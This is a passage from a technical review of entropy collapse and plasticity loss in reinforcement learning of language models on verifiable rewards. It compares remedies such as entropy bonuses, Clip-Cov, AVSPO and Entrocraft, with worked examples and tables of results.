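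Grieco and colleagues then revisited a standard test of plasticity loss, in which a simulated ant has to adapt to a new level of friction every two million steps. Ordinary PPO eventually collapses in this test, but a penalty on large weights prevents this. They recorded how σ changed in a run with the penalty and imposed the same schedule on ordinary PPO, which then performed about as well as PPO with the penalty. The penalty's effect on exploration was enough to explain its benefit, which had seemed to come from protecting the network.

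In another experiment, one joint of the robot arm was locked after training. Agents whose σ was reset to its initial value at that point learned to manage without the joint within 100 iterations. The rest of the network kept its trained weights, so those weights can't have been the main obstacle to adapting.

The formulas do not apply to language models, because a softmax policy's gradient on the logits tends to shrink as the policy narrows. But researchers could adapt the experiment by dividing a stalled language model's logits by a constant greater than 1 in both sampling and training, which raises entropy without changing the network's weights. If learning resumed, low entropy would be the more likely cause of the stall. A continued stall would be harder to interpret, because higher entropy can also come from useless tokens.

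### Whether reinforcement learning causes the damage

These studies provide good evidence that language models can lose plasticity through long pretraining, and weaker evidence that very long SFT has a similar effect. None of them tests whether RLVR reduces a large model's ability to learn from good examples. The studies of small agents used reinforcement learning, but their networks started from random weights. Grieco and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the apparent plasticity loss in those networks was a loss of exploration.

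RLVR is also a less likely cause than pretraining because it involves less training. The mathematics runs in *When RL Fails after SFT* used 512 problems per batch, eight answers per problem and at most 1,024 tokens per answer, or at most 4.2 million generated tokens per batch. A thousand such batches would contain at most 4.2 billion tokens, less than Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used for a single language. Their formula gives a turning point of about 5.7 trillion tokens for a 4-billion-parameter model. Token counts allow only a rough comparison, because policy-gradient updates differ from ordinary prediction and repeated training on a narrow set of problems may do more damage per token.

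Some models may have lost plasticity before reinforcement learning starts. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, while the same formula gives a turning point of about 10 trillion for a model of that size. If the extrapolation holds, a network that learns poorly at the end of an RLVR run may have learned almost as poorly at the beginning. Researchers who measure plasticity only after the run could then wrongly attribute the damage to reinforcement learning.

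The Vietnamese test could help to settle this. Researchers could take checkpoints from the start, middle and end of a long RLVR run on mathematics, train a copy of each on the same text in an unfamiliar language, and compare how quickly the error falls. None of the training text would come from the policy's own samples. If each checkpoint learned more slowly than the one before, even after tuning the learning rate for each, that would be direct evidence that reinforcement learning had reduced the network's plasticity.

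## Trials of remedies

Most remedies for exploration collapse either keep entropy up or create reward differences in groups of answers that have none. Several raise pass@k, but the gains are usually small, and researchers have rarely tried them on a policy that had already collapsed.

### The plain entropy bonus

The oldest remedy adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient λ, to the objective. It helps in robotics and games, but Cui and colleagues found it ineffective for language models, and Shen found only small gains.

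Shen blames the size of the vocabulary. For a single choice, the policy that maximises expected reward plus λ times entropy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where r is the action's reward. A KL penalty with a uniform reference policy has the same optimum. Suppose one action earns 1, all the others earn 0, and λ is 0.1. With 10 actions, the optimal policy chooses the rewarded action 99.96 per cent of the time. With 100,000 actions, it does so 18 per cent of the time, because the small probabilities of the other actions add up.

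For whole answers, Shen proves that if the gradient of the combined objective is no longer than ε, the missing reward is at most

$$
\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\lambda C}+\lambda H\log\frac{|\mathcal A|}{|\mathcal A^*|^{1/H}}.
$$

Here C depends on the policy, H is the maximum length in tokens, $|\mathcal A|$ is the vocabulary size and $|\mathcal A^*|$ is the number of optimal answers. The second term represents the loss from the bonus, which rises with length and vocabulary size and falls when more answers are optimal. In the example with 100,000 actions, this term is 1.15, which is more than the policy could lose, so the formula indicates the direction of the effect better than its size. In a simulation with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal but not when one or five were, which fits the explanation.

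A fixed coefficient can also make entropy unstable. In one of Shen's runs, entropy stayed steady for about 200 steps and then fluctuated wildly, and the test score levelled off.

### AEnt

Shen's method, AEnt, changes the bonus in two ways. It calculates entropy over only the policy's more likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, and it adjusts λ during training. λ rises by a small constant times the shortfall when entropy is below a target range, and falls by the same constant times the excess when entropy is above it. In the run on the MATH problems, the range was 0.15 to 0.24 nats and the constant was 0.002, so an entropy of 0.10 would raise λ from 0.0020 to 0.0021.

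The table gives plain averages of the scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | Plain bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |

On the first model, AEnt reached GRPO's best score in 35 GPU hours, while GRPO took 57. For each method, Shen reported the checkpoint with the highest average test score, which inflates every method's score.

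It is unclear why AEnt works better than the plain bonus. The run on the first model left out a third of the tokens. If this means the least likely third of the vocabulary, about 100,000 tokens remain, and the logarithm in Shen's bound falls by only 3 per cent. The excluded tokens would also have had almost no probability. Adjusting λ does not explain the higher scores either, because a constant coefficient scored about the same in Shen's comparison, though it led to longer answers and an eventual rise in entropy.

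### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues' methods act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance behind falling entropy. Each token's contribution is

$$
c_i=\big(\log\pi(o_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(\hat A_i-\overline{A}\big),
$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. Clip-Cov picks a few tokens at random from those whose contribution lies within a set range and removes their gradients, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) used a range of 1 to 5 and a share of 0.0002, or 200 tokens in a batch of a million.

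KL-Cov instead penalises divergence from the policy that generated the answers, but only on the tokens with the largest contributions. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applied this penalty to the top 0.02 per cent of tokens. At the first update on a batch, the current policy is identical to the one that generated the answers and the gradient of their divergence is zero, so the penalty affects only later updates.

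With the range above, Clip-Cov often can't select likely tokens in successful answers, although the usual explanation is that these methods work by restraining such tokens. If entropy is 0.366 nats, the average log-probability is −0.366, so even a token with probability 1 exceeds it by only 0.366. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, so that token contributes at most 0.97, just below the range. A token with probability 0.01 in a wrong answer with advantage −0.58 contributes about 2.5. Under these conditions, Clip-Cov mainly keeps unlikely tokens from becoming even less likely, which also preserves entropy.

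Cui and colleagues' scores appear in *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the open-source training library verl. Two other teams have since run their own comparisons of Clip-Cov with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks each team used.

| Comparison | Model | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
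| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 50.3% | 52.2% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0% | 45.0% | 43.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2% | 48.2% | – |

The table has no independent result comparable to the large gains on the 32B model. On smaller models, the other teams found little or no gain in accuracy. Results for coverage were also mixed. Jin and colleagues found that Clip-Cov raised pass@64 from 71.3 to 75.8 per cent, the best result among the methods they compared. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues found that Clip-Cov lowered average pass@32 from 74.0 to 71.7 per cent.

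*What Broke & Why* reports a more favourable result from using Clip-Cov in an agent's training run where earlier fixes had failed. Entropy declined slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats.

### REPO and ADAPO

Petrenko and colleagues developed REPO, which changes each token's advantage according to how likely the token is:

$$
A_{\mathrm{REPO}}(a)=A(a)-\beta\,L(a),
$$

where L(a) is the token's log-probability minus the policy's average at that position, and β here is the strength of the correction, not a KL coefficient. For a given β, this has the same average gradient as an entropy bonus. It needs only the probability of the sampled token, which saves memory, but it does not avoid Shen's objection to spreading probability over a huge vocabulary.

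The tested version, REPO-R, sets β to ζ times the absolute value of the advantage. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and ζ is 0.05, the largest value allowed. In a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73, the unlikely token's advantage rises to 1.90 and the likely one's falls to 1.71. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, the unlikely token's penalty shrinks to −0.52 and the likely one's grows to −0.59.

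A controller adjusts ζ to keep entropy near its initial level, doubling ζ when entropy is too low and halving ζ when entropy is too high. For example, if entropy started at 0.30 nats and is now 0.25, one update raises ζ from 0.001 to 0.002, and six such updates raise it to its limit of 0.05. If ζ shrinks below 0.0001, the controller reverses the sign of ζ so that the correction lowers entropy.

ADAPO applies the same idea to DAPO's upper clipping limit. The limit starts at 1.28, and the controller multiplies the part above 1 by 1.05 when entropy is too low and by 0.95 when it is too high. The first adjustment therefore moves the limit to 1.294 or 1.266. The limit can't go above 1.32 or below 1.20.

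Petrenko and colleagues report that both methods kept entropy steady and outperformed the algorithms they modify. The link between preserved entropy and accuracy was stronger on AppWorld than on AIME, perhaps because Qwen3 models had already been heavily optimised for AIME. RLOO, which trains only on fresh samples, had the best results overall without any entropy controller.

Some methods give tokens a larger advantage at positions where the policy is uncertain. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that this amplifies changes in entropy in either direction, so it can speed up a collapse that has already begun. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, a method of this kind ended with an entropy of only 0.017 nats.

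### Extra weight for surprising tokens

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) focuses its correction on the least likely tokens in each batch. When entropy is below a target, it gives these tokens more weight in correct answers and, in one version, less weight in incorrect ones. When entropy is above the target, it reverts to GRPO.

The two-token example shows why a small change in weight can be enough. If every sample has an advantage of 1, sampling the likely token lowers entropy by 0.040 nats per unit of step size, and sampling the unlikely one raises it by 0.356. The likely token comes up nine times as often, so the two effects cancel. Giving the unlikely token 10 per cent more weight makes entropy rise on average. In real training, the extra weight also has to offset the tendency of right answers to contain likelier tokens.

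Luo and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that included multi-turn tool use. Their method kept entropy near its target for more than 5,000 steps on 7B models, and average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was 4 to 8 per cent higher than with DAPO and other baselines.

### Controlling the whole entropy curve

Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, controls entropy by discarding answers with positive advantages when entropy is below a target range and answers with negative advantages when it is above. In a group with two right answers and six wrong ones, a policy with too little entropy would be trained only on the six wrong answers. This tends to raise entropy because even the wrong answers a policy samples are mostly ones to which it already assigns high probability, and making them less likely spreads probability over the alternatives.

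Entrocraft was tested by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 100,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 47 per cent with GRPO and about 53 per cent with Entrocraft, while the plain entropy bonus and Clip-Higher made almost no difference. Average pass@32 rose from 74.0 to 78.2 per cent, but much of that gain comes from solving two more problems out of 30 on AIME and one more out of 40 on AMC. Entrocraft raised accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points when added to GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole answers.

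The more informative experiment compared entropy targets over 400,000 training samples. With a fixed target of 0.5 nats, entropy began to fluctuate sharply after about 200,000 samples, and performance fell. Gradually lowering the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 nats kept training stable. Li and colleagues attribute the instability under the fixed target to a shortage of wrong answers later in training. At a success rate of 95 per cent, a group of eight answers contains an average of 0.4 wrong ones, so updates meant to raise entropy rely on very few samples.

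By the end of the long run, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 16.2 per cent with Entrocraft, 15.0 with Clip-Cov, 13.6 with Clip-Higher and 9.4 with GRPO. On MATH-500, Clip-Cov was ahead of Entrocraft after 300,000 samples, at 79.7 per cent against 79.3, although the paper describes Entrocraft as ahead at every stage.

*GRPODropout* (2026) also reduces collapse by selecting which answers to train on. It then recalculates the advantages so that they remain centred.

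### What sampling temperature can do

Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T, so raising T makes unlikely tokens more common. Suppose one token determines the method, and the right method has a probability of one in ten thousand at T = 1. At T = 2 that probability rises to about 1 per cent, and the chance of seeing the method in a group of eight samples rises from 0.08 per cent to about 8 per cent.

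Raising the sampling temperature also makes nonsense more common, because it affects every position in the answer. Suppose 100,000 useless tokens have a combined probability of 0.01 per cent at each position at T = 1. At T = 1.2, their share would rise to 0.3 per cent, and only 4 per cent of 1,000-token answers would contain none of them. At T = 2, they would make up three quarters of the text. Raising the temperature only at the positions where the method is chosen would avoid this, but it requires knowing which positions those are.

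Raising the temperature can't help with a solution method that is still too improbable to be sampled. It also doesn't repair a network that learns poorly. If the updates also use the temperature-adjusted probabilities, the policy can cancel the change over time by scaling up its logits.

Experiments have not shown that raising the temperature generally helps. He and colleagues, who introduced the Advantage Collapse Rate, compared temperatures and found that the best were between 0.3 and 0.5, well below the usual 1.0. Razin and colleagues also found that higher temperatures did not improve reinforcement learning on their story questions.

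### Discarding groups with identical rewards

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards zero-variance groups and samples more until the batch is full. Every group in the batch then contributes to the gradient, but the extra sampling can take a lot of compute. If a share z of groups has zero variance, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − z) times as many groups. With groups of eight, the multiple is 1.1 at a success rate of 25 per cent and 6.7 at 2 per cent.

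He and colleagues compared this with dropping the zero-variance groups. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 medium-difficulty problems for 500 steps, with three seeds per method.

| Method | MATH accuracy | Share of samples used | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Dropping the groups | 67.1% | 62.4% | 1.0 |
| Dynamic sampling | 68.3% | 54.4% | 1.8 |
| AVSPO | 74.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

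The 100 per cent for GRPO includes groups with zero advantages, which contribute nothing. Dynamic sampling gained 3.3 percentage points over GRPO but used almost twice the sampling, so part of the gain may come from the larger number of useful answers. The method concentrates training on problems that the policy sometimes solves and leaves out those it never solves.

### AVSPO's virtual rewards

He and colleagues' own method, AVSPO, keeps zero-variance groups and gives them nonzero advantages. It adds made-up rewards to the calculation of the group's average and standard deviation, without adding any answers. For an all-right group, the K virtual rewards are spaced evenly between 0 and 1. For an all-wrong group, they run from 0.1 down to 0.1/K. K rises with the Advantage Collapse Rate:

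$$
K=\max\!\big(1,\ \min(G,\ \lceil G\sqrt{\mathrm{ACR}}\,\rceil)\big).
$$

The method adds these rewards only when the rate is above a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and changes during training.

With groups of eight and a rate of 0.55, K is 6. In an all-wrong group, the eight real rewards of 0 and the six virtual rewards average 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.034, so every wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.73. In an all-right group, every answer gets +0.73. Setting the largest virtual reward to 0.1 has practically no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

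Penalising every answer in a group moves the policy away from those answers without steering it towards a correct one. Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.98 to a wrong method, 0.01 to a useless one and 0.01 to the right one. If all eight answers use the wrong method, the update lowers its logit by 0.0146 per unit of step size and raises those of the useless and right methods equally, by 0.0073 each. The update also shrinks as the wrong method's probability approaches 1. In a long answer, it penalises sensible steps as much as the mistake.

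Reinforcing every answer in a group where all are correct makes the policy more likely to repeat them. If one valid method has a probability of 0.90, another 0.09 and a wrong one 0.01, a group that contains only the first method lowers the second method's logit nine times as much as the wrong one's. Over many all-correct groups, these decreases mostly cancel, because groups that include the second method raise its logit again. But once a method is too rare to appear in the samples, nothing offsets the decreases.

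In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with five seeds, GRPO scored 58.6 per cent on MATH-500. Virtual rewards raised the score to 60.8 per cent when used only for groups of all-correct answers, 63.2 per cent when used only for groups of all-wrong answers, and 67.2 per cent when used for both. They helped more in the all-wrong groups, as one would expect if knowing what to avoid is useful.

These gains might be smaller with a training recipe that preserved the models' existing abilities. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, all six models scored lower after GRPO than before training, and five scored lower after AVSPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, fell from 86.3 to 65.3 per cent with GRPO and to 69.7 per cent with AVSPO.

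### Rewards for unlikely answers and pass@k

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) adds a reward based on how an answer's probability ranks within its batch, according to Petrenko and colleagues. The aim is to reinforce rare solutions more strongly. If the less likely of two correct answers in a group of eight earns 1.2 instead of 1, its advantage rises from 1.73 to 1.93, and the other correct answer's advantage falls from 1.73 to 1.51.

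Such a reward also creates differences within a group in which every answer is right, and GRPO magnifies them when it divides by the standard deviation. If seven right answers earn 1 and the eighth earns 1.2, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had been the only right answer. The size of the extra reward hardly matters in that case. Rewarding rare right answers has no effect on a group in which every answer is wrong.

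Another approach trains the policy to maximise pass@k directly. Petrenko and colleagues cite a 2025 method of this kind by Chen, Qin and others. For a problem with success rate p, the gradient of pass@k is

$$
\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.
$$

The gradient of pass@8 is ∇p multiplied by 6.9 when the success rate p is 2 per cent, and by 0.06 when it is 50 per cent. Training for pass@8 therefore gives more weight to hard problems. This could reduce the interference that Nguyen and colleagues describe, in which updates on easy problems make the policy worse at hard ones.

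For a single problem, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient ∇p multiplied by a factor between 0 and k, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. The two gradients point in the same direction, so pass@k training doesn't directly favour a second way of solving the problem. It also can't rescue a problem with almost no chance of success, because ∇p approaches zero and the factor is never more than k.

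### Partial solutions from another source

If the policy never reaches a right answer on its own, showing it part of a solution can help it find one. If a hint raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01 per cent to 25 per cent, the share of groups of eight attempts with both right and wrong answers rises from 0.08 per cent to 90 per cent. Qu and colleagues used the openings of human solutions as hints. Scaf-GRPO, which He and colleagues cite, adds progressively more help to the prompt.

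Shen and colleagues use solution openings from a weaker model, mainly to make the policy explore. Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.2-1B writes a solution, and the researchers cut it where the larger model's entropy drops most sharply from one step to the next. The larger model continues from this opening in a fifth of training cases and is given only the problem in the rest. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

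| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| Llama openings | 38.2% | 69.1% |
| Gemma openings | 39.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO | 40.1% | 69.3% |
| Gemma openings | 40.1% | 71.2% |

Gemma's openings restored only part of the pass@128 lost during GRPO training, about two thirds on the first model and more than half on the second.

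The benefit of the openings rarely came from their accuracy. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged 200 openings from each source and found that most of those from Gemma and Llama were misleading or offered no real guidance. Openings from Qwen models were more accurate, but training with them gave a smaller gain or none. Shen and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar text helps by pushing the policy away from its usual behaviour. This is plausible, but the gains varied irregularly with how often the openings were used. Using Gemma's openings in 20, 50 and 100 per cent of cases gave a pass@128 of 70.7, 67.9 and 68.5 per cent, so chance may account for some of the differences.

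Coverage may also not have fully recovered because the objective trains the policy to continue from a supplied opening, whereas at test time the policy has to write the opening itself. Zhou and Li found that RLVR mainly suppressed the first steps of lost solutions, and that the policy could often still complete those solutions once started.

### When entropy is too high

Keeping entropy high can make a policy less reliable. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on mathematics but also tested it on programming problems. All runs in the table made four updates per batch. The adaptive bonus increases its coefficient when entropy falls below a target and is otherwise off.

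| Method | Final entropy (nats per token) | Mathematics pass@1 | Programming pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 6.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 7.6% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 3.6% |

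The untrained model also scored 3.6 per cent on programming. During training, higher entropy went with lower programming accuracy (rank correlation −0.89). For most of these methods, pass@64 on programming stayed between 32 and 35 per cent, so the policies could still solve about as many problems, but in a smaller share of attempts. This may be because code needs every token to be right, and a high-entropy policy makes more small mistakes.

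Jin and colleagues found that policies whose entropy had collapsed became overconfident and gave more similar probabilities to right and wrong answers. A positive entropy bonus reduced both problems.

Entropy can also rise until training becomes unstable. Li and colleagues saw this with Clip-Cov, and MATH-500 accuracy fell from 79.7 to 77.5 per cent between 300,000 and 400,000 samples. Shen found that a constant bonus eventually made answers longer and their reasoning repetitive, without improving accuracy. These findings and the fixed-target result favour high entropy early in training and a gradual decline later, though Li and colleagues' comparison used only one small model family and one subject.

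### Prevention and repair

Almost all of these trials started from ordinary base, instruction-tuned or distilled models, so they tested whether a remedy can prevent or slow collapse, not whether it can reverse it. A remedy that prevents collapse may not reverse it, because many of the methods only rescale existing updates, and a group with identical rewards produces no update to rescale.

| Remedy | Effect on a group with identical rewards |
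|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, AEnt | Still raises entropy |
| Clip-Cov, KL-Cov | Little or none |
| REPO-R, ADAPO, STARE, Entrocraft | None |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces the group |
| AVSPO | Pushes every answer up or down |
| Rewards for unlikely right answers | Creates differences if all are right, none if all are wrong |
| pass@k training | None |
| Partial solutions | Can turn an all-wrong group into a mixed one |

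Clip-Cov, a preventive method, can stop working when accuracy collapses. In Yu and colleagues' 7B run with Clip-Cov, accuracy fell to almost zero, and most updates then contained no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Accuracy stayed near zero after that.

Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus comes closer to repairing collapse. Entropy first fell sharply and then climbed back to its target, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving. But the bonus was in use from the start of training, and the policy had not spent long in a collapsed state.

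Remedies tested on policies narrowed by SFT gave mixed results. Aphale and Liu's KL penalty and label smoothing failed, but Liu and colleagues found that blending an over-trained model with its base model helped. Tiwari and colleagues obtained large gains by changing the prompt for a policy that had stalled after earlier reinforcement learning. None of these experiments shows which remedy works best after RLVR itself has driven entropy close to zero.

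The evidence for prevention has weaknesses too. Most runs trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, although a few used 32B models, and Petrenko and colleagues and Luo and colleagues also tested agents that use tools. Few studies seem to include repeated runs. Petrenko and colleagues averaged three seeds, and He and colleagues used three to five in their main comparisons, but many of the other reported gains are only one or two percentage points.

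The researchers who proposed a method usually also set up its baselines. Clip-Cov produced smaller gains when other teams tested it, which may reflect different models and settings but also suggests that first results can be too optimistic. A fairer trial would give every method the same tuning budget and number of samples. To also test whether the methods can repair a collapsed model, it would start each one from the same collapsed checkpoint and use ordinary GRPO from that checkpoint as the control.
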